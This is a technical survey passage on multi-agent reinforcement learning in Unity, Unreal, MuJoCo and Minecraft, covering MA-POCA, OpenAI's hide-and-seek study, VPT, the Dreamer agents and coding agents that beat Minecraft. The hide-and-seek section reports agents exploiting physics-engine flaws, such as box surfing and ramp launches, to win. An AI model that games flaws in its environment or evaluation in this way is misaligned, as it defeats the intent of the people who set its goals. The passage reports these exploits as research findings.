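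The network also has to learn to ignore the placeholders. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training networks to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with zeros filling the empty places. An ordinary fully connected network took longer to learn as the possible number of zeros grew. A network with attention, which received only the actual values, learned faster and handled varying input counts better. When the placeholder was 0.4, the fully connected network could not solve the task, because 0.4 could also be an actual value.

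MA-POCA applies attention to the team. During training, a second network called the critic predicts the team's future reward from the observations of all active agents. An encoder $g$ turns each observation into a vector. A self-attention block (RSA in the formula) then adjusts each vector according to the others and averages the results into one vector of fixed length, however many agents there are. With $k_t$ agents active at step $t$, the critic's prediction is

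$$V_t = V_\phi\big(\mathrm{RSA}(g(o_t^1), \dots, g(o_t^{k_t}))\big)$$

The critic learns by comparing this prediction with what happened next. Looking $n$ steps ahead, the team's return is

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_{t+n}$$

and the training target $y_t$ is a weighted average over all $n$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. The term $V_{t+n}$ uses whichever agents are active at that later step. If five agents are present now and four at the next step, the value of the four flows back into the target for all five, including the one that has just died. The same rule handles agents that appear partway through an episode.

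That leaves the question of which agent earned the reward. MA-POCA builds on an older algorithm, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). COMA makes the comparison suggested for the cars at the junction, but averages over everything the agent might have done instead of using one default action. Write $Q$ for the team's expected return from state $s$ after a set of actions. The baseline for agent $j$ and its advantage, the amount by which its action beat the baseline, are

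$$b_j = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_j}\big[Q(s, (a^{-j}, a'))\big], \qquad A_j = y_t - b_j$$

Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. MA-POCA estimates $b_j$ with another attention network, which receives the observations and actions of the other agents but only the observation of agent $j$. Because $j$'s action is not an input, the network's best prediction is an average over the actions $j$ might take. The method doesn't need to list those actions, so it also works for continuous ones, such as setting a steering angle.

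Suppose an agent in Dungeon Escape is standing next to the green dragon. If it sacrifices itself by hitting the dragon, four agents remain with a key on the floor, a state to which the trained critic assigns a value of 0.84. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no immediate reward, the one-step value of hitting the dragon is 0.99 × 0.84, or 0.83. If the agent turns aside, all five survive but the dragon keeps heading for the portal, and the value is 0.30. The agent currently hits the dragon a quarter of the time, so its baseline is 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.43. The advantage is 0.40 for hitting the dragon and −0.13 for turning aside, so training makes the sacrifice more likely. Under PPO the sacrifice has a value of 0 because the agent receives nothing afterwards, while a survivor might still collect a reward.

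The experiments matched this reasoning. Cohen and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times on each of four tasks, and PPO settled on a worse policy in all four. In Dungeon Escape, PPO agents escaped in roughly half the episodes, when one of them bumped into the green dragon by accident, and their reward fell during training as they learned to avoid it. In that task and in Baton Pass, where each agent has to create its successor, MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA with absorbing states and varied less between runs. COMA eventually reached the best policy, so the gain was mainly in training time. In the two tasks with a fixed number of agents, pushing blocks and covering targets, MA-POCA was only slightly faster.

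The comparison is fairly clean because the two versions of the critic differed mainly in how they took in the agents. However, attention has a second benefit, which is that the order in which the agents are listed doesn't affect it. The small lead in the fixed-size tasks suggests that this helped too. A run that combined attention with placeholders would have separated the two effects. Cohen and colleagues also designed both tasks that showed large gains, because they found no existing tasks in which agents came and went.

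### Hide-and-seek and flaws in the physics

Competition can produce behaviour that no one rewarded directly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and no agent earned a reward. After that, each hider received a reward of 1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

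The teams trained by self-play with PPO and went through six strategies. The episode counts below are approximate totals from the start of training.

| Strategy | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | 110 million |
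| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

In Baker and colleagues' standard set-up, the agents took 31.7 billion frames of simulation, run over 34 hours, to reach the ramp defence. That is about 259,000 frames a second, far more than one copy of a game engine could supply. When the researchers cut each update from 64,000 chunks of experience to 16,000 or fewer, the agents never reached this defence. They also developed fewer strategies when the layout varied less.

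The skills were quite specific to the game. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same objects, and the earlier training helped with three of them. But agents that started from scratch learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly faster than the trained agents, even though the hiders had built shelters in millions of games.

Seekers could ride boxes, or "box surf", because of a flaw in the simulator that let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker on top of a box could grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers hadn't expected this and had thought the ramp defence was the final stage.

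OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* warns that agents often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways the builders did not intend. Packt Hub relayed several of OpenAI's examples. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. In rare cases, a hider took a box and kept running away with it, until the researchers penalised leaving the area.

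More accurate contact physics might have prevented the launches, but not box surfing, which came from a rule that let agents push themselves even when they weren't on the ground. Roboticists already respected the physics engine, MuJoCo, for its accuracy. Domain randomization would not have helped much either, since an agent can surf on a light box or a heavy one. The remedy is to change the rule so that agents can push themselves only when they are on the ground.

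Flaws like this do more damage in multi-agent training because opposing agents adapt to them. The hiders learned to lock every box as a defence against an attack that is impossible with real boxes. If a robotics team copied their policy onto real machines, the robots would waste time on that defence even if they never tried to surf. Researchers can find such habits by running the trained agents in a second physics engine and checking which strategies still work.

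How much this matters depends on the experiment's purpose. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition alone would produce a series of new strategies, and box surfing is as much a new strategy as ramp use. A games company may even want its agents to find flaws, such as a solid wall they can get through, so that developers can fix them. Unity lists automated testing of game builds among the uses of ML-Agents.

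### Unreal platforms with trained agents

Recent research platforms on Unreal have more detailed scenes than the Unity tasks above, and several include their own tests. TongSIM runs on Unreal 5.6, is controlled by a Python program, and has 115 indoor scenes and a continuous outdoor town. Sun and colleagues loaded many separate copies of a task into one running engine. Steps per second rose almost in proportion to the number of copies at first, then levelled off as communication and scheduling took up more of the time.

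In TongSIM's main multi-agent training task, five agents search for ten supplies after a flood while avoiding ten moving hazards. Each supply takes two agents to collect. Collecting a supply earns 10 points, and hitting a hazard loses 1. Ninety per cent of an agent's reward comes from its own results and the rest from the group's. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of PPO. In one, each agent learned entirely from its own observations. In the other, called MAPPO, a shared critic had information about the whole scene during training. MAPPO averaged 19.24 points per agent, the independent version 14.75, and random movement −6.51.

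A shared critic probably helped, but Sun and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 30% lead is. The task also makes little use of Unreal's images. The agents sense distance, direction and speed through 30 rays and choose a movement in two dimensions, so a much simpler program could have simulated nearly the same task.

TongSIM's crowd test uses more of the scene but involves no learning. A four-legged robot must cross a circle 40 metres wide where 30 pedestrians are walking. The pedestrians follow the social force model, a set of hand-written rules that treats people as if they repelled one another. A person steering the robot by keyboard succeeded every time and scored 92.7 out of 100, with points for speed, safety and keeping a polite distance. Two conventional path planners succeeded in 60% and 10% of attempts and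 scored 43.1 and 10.4. These scores depend on the pedestrian rules, since real people would step aside for a robot in ways the model may not include.

Sun and colleagues also tested language models in TongSIM without training them. The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.5 out of 100 on eight kinds of household task. It also led a more social test with 47.8. In that test, a model had to question simulated guests about their preferences and quarrels and then seat them in a room. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the scores mainly show how models performed in 2025.

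*UnrealZoo* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines 100 artist-made Unreal scenes, from supermarkets to a 16-square-kilometre medieval landscape, with people, animals, vehicles and robots that a program can control. Python code sends text commands to a plugin called UnrealCV+, which can process commands for many agents in one batch. With images of 640 by 480 pixels, the platform ran at 54 frames a second with two agents and 16 with ten. If every agent received an image at every frame, the total still rose from 108 images a second to 160.

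In Zhong and colleagues' main multi-agent test, a tracker must follow one person through a crowd. A run succeeds if the tracker keeps up for 500 steps. They trained their learned tracker on 100,000 recorded steps from eight environments. They compared it with a simple feedback controller, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenVLA, a robot-arm model they retrained on the same recordings. The table gives the share of successful runs in four test environments.

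| Tracker | No other people | Four others | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Feedback controller | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| OpenVLA | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o and OpenVLA often followed the wrong person. GPT-4o was also slow to respond. When Zhong and colleagues cut a learned tracker from 30 decisions a second to three, its success rate fell from 92% to 34%. Comparing a small, fast network with a large, slow one therefore partly measures speed.

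Variety in the training scenes also helped. Zhong and colleagues recorded the same number of steps from one, two or eight environments and tested the resulting trackers in 16 new ones. Success generally improved with the number of environments, and since the amount of data was equal, the improvement must have come from the variety. This is a good reason to use a large collection of scenes, but it is weaker evidence about learning in groups, because only the tracker learned and the crowd was part of its surroundings.

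UnrealZoo avoids some physics flaws by not simulating the forces involved in certain interactions. For example, a door is either open or closed, and a character opens it by playing an animation rather than turning a handle. Agents can't exploit errors in how the handle is simulated, but they can't learn to use one either. The platform is therefore better suited to research on where to go and whom to follow than to research on handling objects.

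### Unreal platforms without training results

VirtualEnv tests how well language models plan. Its Python interface gives a model a description of the scene and carries out high-level instructions such as walking to a cupboard or opening it. Swain and colleagues tested eight language models on five household tasks without training them. On the two tasks that involved several agents, preparing food and cleaning a room, success rates ranged from 0.68 for a version of Llama 4 to 0.93 for Claude 3 Opus, both of which newer models have overtaken.

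Swain and colleagues conclude that agents perform better when they work together. On food preparation, Claude 3 Opus improved from 0.88 alone to 0.92 in a team, and GPT-4o from 0.68 to 0.75. These gains are only one to two standard deviations, so they are suggestive at best. In the recorded runs, one agent would fetch utensils while another operated the appliances. Teamwork also introduced coordination problems, which accounted for 14% of all failures. The platform includes escape rooms at four levels of difficulty, some with misleading clues, but Swain and colleagues report no scores for them.

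*SPEAR* (Roberts, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for controlling Unreal and reports no learning results. Most Unreal simulators have a Python interface written by hand, one function at a time. SPEAR instead uses Unreal's reflection system, the engine's catalogue of its own functions and variables. A plugin looks up functions by name and calls them, which gives Python access to more than 14,000 functions. Commands travel over a network connection, and large images can pass through memory shared by Python and Unreal.

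A researcher can group commands so that they all run within a single frame, in the order they appear in the Python program. This is particularly useful with many agents, since eight cars, for example, could receive their actions in the same frame and in the same order every time. The grouping controls only commands sent from Python. The engine still determines the order in which any scripts already in the scene run.

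Roberts and colleagues controlled people, a car and several robots in Epic's sample projects and measured rendering speed. SPEAR delivered 1920 by 1080 pixel images to Python at 56 a second, or 73 with a two-frame delay. UnrealCV+ delivered 3.5 a second in the same scene. Zhong and colleagues had measured 83 a second for UnrealCV+ on the same model of graphics card, but in other scenes and with about 15% as many pixels per image. Speeds reported in separate papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a platform.

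In *OpenBot-Fleet* (2024), researchers first trained policies for small wheeled robots in simple, randomly generated Unity rooms, using ML-Agents. They then tested and fine-tuned the policies in realistic interiors from an earlier version of SPEAR before putting them on real robots. Most of the trial and error took place in the Unity rooms, which took little compute to simulate.

Physics remains the weaker side of these platforms, and several groups are trying to add it from an outside engine. The physics engine MuJoCo is a natural complement because, as *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) notes, it lacks photorealistic rendering. TongSIM has an experimental mode in which MuJoCo computes all movement and Unreal only draws the result. Roberts and colleagues show a similar setup, in which a user pushes a chair in MuJoCo and the chair in the Unreal scene moves with it. Neither group has yet reported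 training agents this way.

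## Experiments with learning agents in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game about collecting materials and building things in a world made of metre-wide cubes. Its graphics are much simpler than Unreal's. Its physics is cruder than MuJoCo's and too unrealistic for testing a braking controller. For example, if a player cuts away the trunk of a tree, the top stays in the air, and one slot in the player's inventory can hold 64 blocks of stone, which would weigh more than 150 tonnes.

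Researchers use Minecraft for the range and complexity of its tasks. Each new game generates a new world, and a player can dig up or build on almost any part of it. The game has hundreds of items, most of which require other items first. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to work through them all. Because the game is so popular, there is also a huge amount of human play to learn from. Its tasks have complex logic, but it simulates real-world physics with very little fidelity.

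### From a log to a diamond

The best-known task is to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing in a random place. The table shows the steps, with the rewards from a 2021 contest that Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) describe in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*.

| Item | How the player gets it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree trunk | 1 |
| Planks | One log makes four | 2 |
| Sticks | Two planks make four | 4 |
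| Crafting table | Four planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks | 8 |
| Stone | Mine it with a wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Eight stone | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Three stone and two sticks | 32 |
| Iron ore | Mine it with a stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in the furnace, with fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Three ingots and two sticks | 256 |
| Diamond | Mine it with an iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

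A perfect episode earns 1,571 points. The agent is rewarded only for the first of each item, but it needs several of some items. The crafting table and the three pickaxes take 11 planks, so the agent needs at least three logs, though only the first earns a reward. It also needs 11 stone, three iron ore and some fuel.

Random exploration rarely gets past the first row. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that a player facing a tree, using the ordinary mouse and keyboard, has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. If a random policy presses the button half the time, the chance of 60 presses in a row is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. At the game's 20 steps per second, the expected wait is about 3.7 billion years, even if the agent never looks away from the tree. Diamonds are also scarce, and Guss and colleagues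 report that iron is 20 times as common.

Every experiment below makes the task easier, for instance with simpler controls or recordings of people playing. These choices affect the scores at least as much as the learning algorithms do.

### Project Malmo

Much of this research runs on Project Malmo, a modification of Minecraft developed at Microsoft that lets an outside program control a player. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) presented it in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*.

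A researcher describes each experiment in a text file called a mission. Microsoft's *How does the platform work?* lists a mission's main parts: the world, what the agent observes, what earns a reward, and what ends the mission. The world can be artificial, as in a mission from slides by Hofmann (2017), one of Malmo's developers, which starts with a flat plain and adds objects to it. A sample file by the blogger El Bruno (2017) gives the agent the types of the blocks around it, whatever lies in its line of sight, and a list of nearby creatures and objects, so an agent can play without processing images.

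Agents in Malmo act by sending short commands. *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)*, a guide for MOSAIC, another research tool, explains that in continuous mode "move 1" sets a speed that lasts until the agent sends "move 0". El Bruno's file sets the top turning speed at 180 degrees per second, so an agent turning at that speed rotates another 90 degrees if it takes half a second to choose its next command. A slow policy fails differently in Unity's toolkit, which replaces a missing action with zero, whereas Malmo continues the old one.

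A mission file for several agents has a section for each one, with its own observations and rewards. Each agent runs its own copy of Minecraft, and one copy hosts the world that the others join. Guss and colleagues mention two early contests on Malmo. In one, agents worked in pairs on a shared task. In the other, MARLÖ, groups of agents played three games with changing layouts. People can join the same worlds, so Malmo also suits studies with human partners.

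Running all these copies for a large group of agents takes a lot of computing power. Minecraft also has to open a window and draw to it, so Microsoft's *Project Malmo Documentation* states that Malmo needs a machine with a desktop environment. Even when the agents need no camera, researchers can't simply switch off rendering as they can in Unity.

### The MineRL competitions

The MineRL competitions tested how much agents could learn from limited practice with the help of recordings of human play. The organisers built a simpler interface on top of Malmo, in which an agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of its items, and crafts with a single action instead of a series of mouse movements. They also released more than 60 million steps of recorded human play, or about 830 hours. Because they had stored the game's network messages instead of video, they could replay the recordings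 with different textures and lighting.

In the 2019 final, teams submitted learning programs, and the organisers trained each one from scratch. Each program could use up to 8 million frames (about 110 hours of play) and six days of computing. The organisers also changed the action space and used textures that no team had seen, which made it hard to win with rules written for one version of the game.

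No team obtained a diamond. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) report a best score of 61.61 in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. On the very similar 2021 scale, an agent that reliably made everything up to the furnace and stone pickaxe would have earned 99. The second-placed team scored 42.41 with policies trained only on the recordings. The best team that used no human data came eighth, with 8.25. The teams differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the recordings helped more than 110 hours of trial and error did.

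In 2021 the organisers ran two tracks. The research track kept the 8-million-frame limit and scrambled the observations and actions so that participants could not interpret them. The other track allowed almost any method.

Team X3 entered both tracks, and its score depended heavily on each track's rules. It won the research track with 76.97, compared with 39.55 for the best valid entry in 2020. In the open track, it used hand-written rules for everything except chopping trees, scored 442.38, and obtained a diamond in 10% of its runs.

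The open track's winner, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.55 and found diamonds in 21 of 100 episodes, the first diamonds found in any MineRL competition. The team trained its agent with reinforcement learning, but also chose 20 useful actions for it, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed extra rewards. Training took 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the research track's limit.

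### Learning from unlabelled video

The internet has far more Minecraft video than MineRL's 830 hours, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed. Baker, who also led the hide-and-seek study, worked with colleagues at OpenAI on a way to recover them. Their method, Video PreTraining or VPT, relies on an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from what happened before and after it. If $o_t$ is the image at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, a policy and an inverse dynamics model estimate

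$$\text{policy: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad \text{inverse dynamics: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T), \quad T > t$$

The policy has to predict what a player would do next, which depends on the player's intentions. The inverse dynamics model also receives the later frames. If the view swings right in the next frame, the player almost certainly moved the mouse right.

The team paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. A model trained on 1,962 hours of this play learned to identify key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and later tests suggested that 100 hours would have been nearly as good. The team then filtered 270,000 hours of online video down to 70,000 usable ones, and the model labelled the actions in this footage. A policy network learned to imitate the labelled videos over about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

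Imitation alone produced a weak player that made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues therefore trained it further on videos of the opening minutes of the game, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for each item up to a diamond pickaxe. This last stage took about 14 billion frames, or 22 years of play.

The reinforcement learning stage also penalised the policy for moving too far from the one learned by imitation. An agent gets no reward for knowing how to use a furnace while it practises chopping trees, so it can lose that skill before it first has iron to smelt. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

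The table compares the final agent with people who had the same goal and ten minutes to reach it.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | VPT agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Most people who found a diamond went on to make a diamond pickaxe, but the agent seldom did. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so finding one isn't enough.

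An agent that started from random weights and used the same mouse and keyboard controls never learned to collect logs reliably. This is good evidence that training on the videos solved the exploration problem, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning requires the videos when the controls are easier.

### Diamonds without human data

DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without any human recordings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and *Nature* published a later version in 2025 under the title *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. While it plays, DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next. In simplified form, the model computes

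$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is a memory of what has happened, $z_t$ is a compressed description of the current observation, and $\hat z_t$ and $\hat r_t$ are predictions of that description and of the reward. To practise, the agent starts from a real moment and then, for about 15 steps, chooses an action and uses the predicted description in place of a real one. A critic, like the one in MA-POCA, estimates the rewards after those steps. The policy learns from these imagined sequences, so it gets much more practice from each real step.

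Hafner and colleagues used the MineRL interface with one-step crafting. They gave the agent a small image, the number of each item it held, a record of the items it had already obtained, and its health and hunger. Each of the 12 items earned 1 point. They also changed how blocks break, following an earlier project, because a policy that picks actions at random is unlikely to keep a button pressed for long. This change removes much of the difficulty of getting the first log.

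In all ten training runs, DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each run used one graphics processor for about nine days. Three other algorithms trained in the same environment found none. DreamerV3's average return was 9.1, compared with 5.1 for PPO, the algorithm used in most of the Unity experiments.

However, at the end of training DreamerV3 still obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Every agent found diamonds at least once, so the experiment showed that agents can discover the whole chain, which was the open problem, but they did not complete it reliably.

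The 100 million steps amount to about 58 days of play. The whole system, running 64 copies of the game, advanced about 130 steps a second, far below the rate of the hide-and-seek training in MuJoCo. Much of DreamerV3's time probably went into updating its networks, so the figure doesn't measure Minecraft's own speed. But the team used 64 copies instead of its usual 16 because the game was slow.

### Learning from recordings alone

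DreamerV3 had to play the game to learn. A robot that learned this way could break things while it practised, so the next version, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe training its world model on the 2,541 hours of play by paid players that OpenAI had released. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The agent did not act in the actual game until they tested it.

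Dreamer 4 has to play Minecraft with the mouse and keyboard, including in the crafting menus. In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. Another agent, based on Gemma 3, a model already trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

Dreamer 4 also had help with planning during the test, when a fixed list of prompts specified which item to pursue next. DreamerV3 had to learn the order itself.

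Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 beat OpenAI's agent with a hundredth of the data. They compare Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours that OpenAI collected, but OpenAI trained its policy on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, which makes the ratio about 28 to 1. The OpenAI agent in this comparison had learned only by imitation. The version that found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes was excluded because it had also practised in the game.

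Dreamer 4's world model is itself a simulator, learned from video instead of written by programmers. In a test, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves. A game engine stores the contents of a chest exactly, however long the chest stays closed. The learned model also requires a lot of computation, producing 21 frames a second for one player on a powerful graphics processor, about the rate at which Minecraft itself runs.

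### Agents that write programs

Voyager, a system from 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls Minecraft characters. Voyager saved the programs that worked and could reuse them in later ones. GPT-4 also suggested each new goal. Its network never changed, so Voyager learned only by adding to its collection of code. It progressed about as far through the item chain as DreamerV3.

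The Mineflayer library provides many of the skills that the other agents had to learn. A single instruction can send a character to a place, and the library plans the route and issues the key presses. Digging up a block also takes a single command, which removes the expected wait of billions of years for a log.

By October 2026, agents of this kind could finish the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a general coding agent received one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon. This is much harder than obtaining a diamond, because the team has to enter a second dimension for materials, find an underground portal, and destroy ten crystals that keep healing the dragon. The agents had no instructions about strategy and no ready-made tools apart from Mineflayer and its route planner.

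The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. They were often better at mathematics than at fighting. One agent located the portal by throwing two magical eyes, which fly towards it, and calculating where their measured paths crossed. The estimate was 43 metres off after a journey of 1.3 kilometres. The dragon then killed the agents 69 times before they had destroyed all the crystals and could kill it. The computing cost about $520 at introductory list prices.

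Faldor and colleagues disclose several advantages their agents had. Mineflayer reports blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, neither of which a human player can see. The game was on Easy, and the language model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. They made only one run, so the success rate is unknown. They call the run the first autonomous completion of the game, but they cite two hobby projects that had reported killing the dragon. One supplied 37 Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on the Peaceful setting, so the claim depends on how much human help an autonomous completion can include.

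Some newer tests combine the two approaches. *Mine Odyssey (2026)* gives agents screenshots, which show what a human player would see, but lets them control the character by writing scripts with loops and calculations. The agent doesn't get a list of every nearby block, so it has to work out where it is from the picture.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The table shows what each agent had to work with. The last column is the share of episodes in which it obtained a diamond.

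| Agent | Observations | Controls | Learned from | Time limit | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome, 2021 | Small image, item counts | 20 chosen actions | 2.5 billion frames of play | 15 minutes | 21% |
| VPT, 2022 | Image | Mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of video, then 14 billion frames of play | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Small image, item counts, health | One-step crafting, altered block breaking | 100 million frames of play | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
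| Dreamer 4, 2025 | Image, prompts for the next item | Mouse and keyboard | 2,541 hours of recorded play | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
| Gemini team, 2026 | Exact game data, some of it hidden from players | Programs | General training | None | Obtained in its single run |

The results in the last column can't be compared directly, because the agents worked under different conditions. WinOrGoHome and VPT have similar results, but VPT had less time and had to drag items around a menu with a mouse. WinOrGoHome could craft with one action, but it learned by reinforcement instead of starting from videos. Dreamer 4 reached 0.7%, compared with 0.4% for DreamerV3. It had twice as long per episode and a list of subgoals, but its controls were harder and it had no practice in the game.

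The amount of computation varies even more. VPT's imitation stage took about 6,500 processor-days and a DreamerV3 run took nine, although the processors were different models. VPT's later practice stage also used 140 times as many frames as DreamerV3.

Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies. DreamerV3 and PPO had the same controls and number of steps, so the difference in their results comes from the algorithms and their settings. To compare agents from different studies, researchers would have to rerun them with the same interface, time limit and set of worlds, and report the resources used in training alongside the success rate.

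Researchers in 2026 still use several versions of the diamond task, so a claim that an agent "obtains diamonds" needs a description of the test. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents (2026)* keeps the small image and 15-minute limit of MineRL but averages results over 500 episodes. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents (2026)* divides the route to a diamond into 10 milestones and adds 14 more for the dragon.

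### Crafter and Craftax

Researchers interested mainly in Minecraft's chain of items can study it in a simpler game. Hafner created one in 2021 called Crafter, which is played without a mouse on a flat grid viewed from above. The player still collects wood, makes pickaxes, mines iron and looks for diamonds, and also has to eat, drink, sleep and fight monsters. Collecting wood takes one action instead of 60 in a row.

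Craftax, released in 2024, includes a new version of Crafter that runs on a graphics processor. Its developers, Matthews and colleagues, report that this version is up to 250 times as fast as the original and that PPO can train on a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. That is at least 278,000 steps a second, including the time spent on learning, or about 2,000 times the rate of DreamerV3's Minecraft training. The simulator accounts for only part of this gap because the two algorithms do different amounts of computation per step.

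Craftax also has a larger game with dungeons below the starting level. Tasks of this kind can still be long. In *CODE-SHARP (2026)*, for example, making iron armour requires three coal, three iron, and a furnace next to a crafting table.

The speed lets researchers repeat an experiment many times. Hafner and colleagues used Crafter and a 3D maze task to compare six sizes of DreamerV3. Larger networks scored higher and needed less practice. Running all six even once in Minecraft would have taken weeks of processor time.

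The simplified games are a reasonable place to study planning, exploration and memory, but researchers can't use them to test whether an agent can recognise a cave at night or handle a menu with a mouse. Results on exploration could also depend on what the games leave out, because an agent that gets wood with one action faces a much easier search. A good use of Craftax would be to try a hundred ideas there and take the best few to Minecraft.

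### Does skill in Minecraft transfer?

Many of these projects have aims beyond the game. Baker and colleagues hope to apply their method to ordinary computer use, and the company Pantograph describes its Minecraft model as a step towards robots. DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, which is strong evidence that the algorithm works across different tasks. However, it trained a new network for each benchmark, so nothing it learned in Minecraft helped it on the others.

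There is some evidence of transfer within Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on video from all three of the game's dimensions but gave it recorded actions from only one. By one measure of image accuracy, the model gained 76% of the benefit of having actions from all three. It had learned what the controls do in dimensions where it had no recorded actions, though it still needed video of those dimensions. Pantograph's model, which takes a picture of the desired result as its goal, can achieve goals it never trained on, but *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (Pantograph, 2026) states that the model can act only in Minecraft.

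The evidence for transfer into Minecraft is stronger. In the 2021 competition, one team found that a network already trained on English text learned the game faster than a similar network trained from scratch. The agent built on Gemma 3 benefited from its earlier training on images and text. The most striking case is the Gemini team, whose agents used programming ability and knowledge of the game that they already had.

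Faldor and colleagues argue that the same long-term planning and teamwork matter in software engineering. That seems plausible, but their agents were already good programmers, and a day in Minecraft didn't change their networks. To test whether skills learned in Minecraft transfer to other tasks, researchers would have to train one copy of a model in Minecraft and another for the same time on something else, then compare how quickly each learns a third task, such as controlling a robot arm. None of the experiments described here includes that comparison.

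## Minecraft studies with human partners and teams of agents

The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft were copies of one model, so each had teammates that reasoned much as it did. Human partners are harder to plan for because they can't play a million practice games with an agent, and they change their tactics when they see how it behaves.

Minecraft makes partnerships between people and agents fairly easy to study. Many people already know the controls, and players can talk by text chat. They work on the same blocks, so each can help the other or undo the other's work. Researchers can also log every move on both sides and check later what a player had seen before making a decision. ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that researchers at Arizona State University chose the game in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions, because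 it was popular and easy to customise.

### The pig chase

In 2017 Microsoft ran the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge on its Malmo platform. More than 80 student teams from 26 countries entered, according to Microsoft's *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*. In the challenge, two agents take turns moving around a small pen that contains a pig and has two exits. They catch the pig by surrounding it, with the help of the pen's walls. One agent can do this alone in a few positions, such as when the pig is standing in an exit, but the other positions require both agents.

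| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The pig is caught | 25 for each agent |
| An agent reaches an exit first | 5 for that agent |
| An agent takes a step | −1 for that agent |

A game ends when either of the first two events happens, after 25 steps, or after about 100 seconds.

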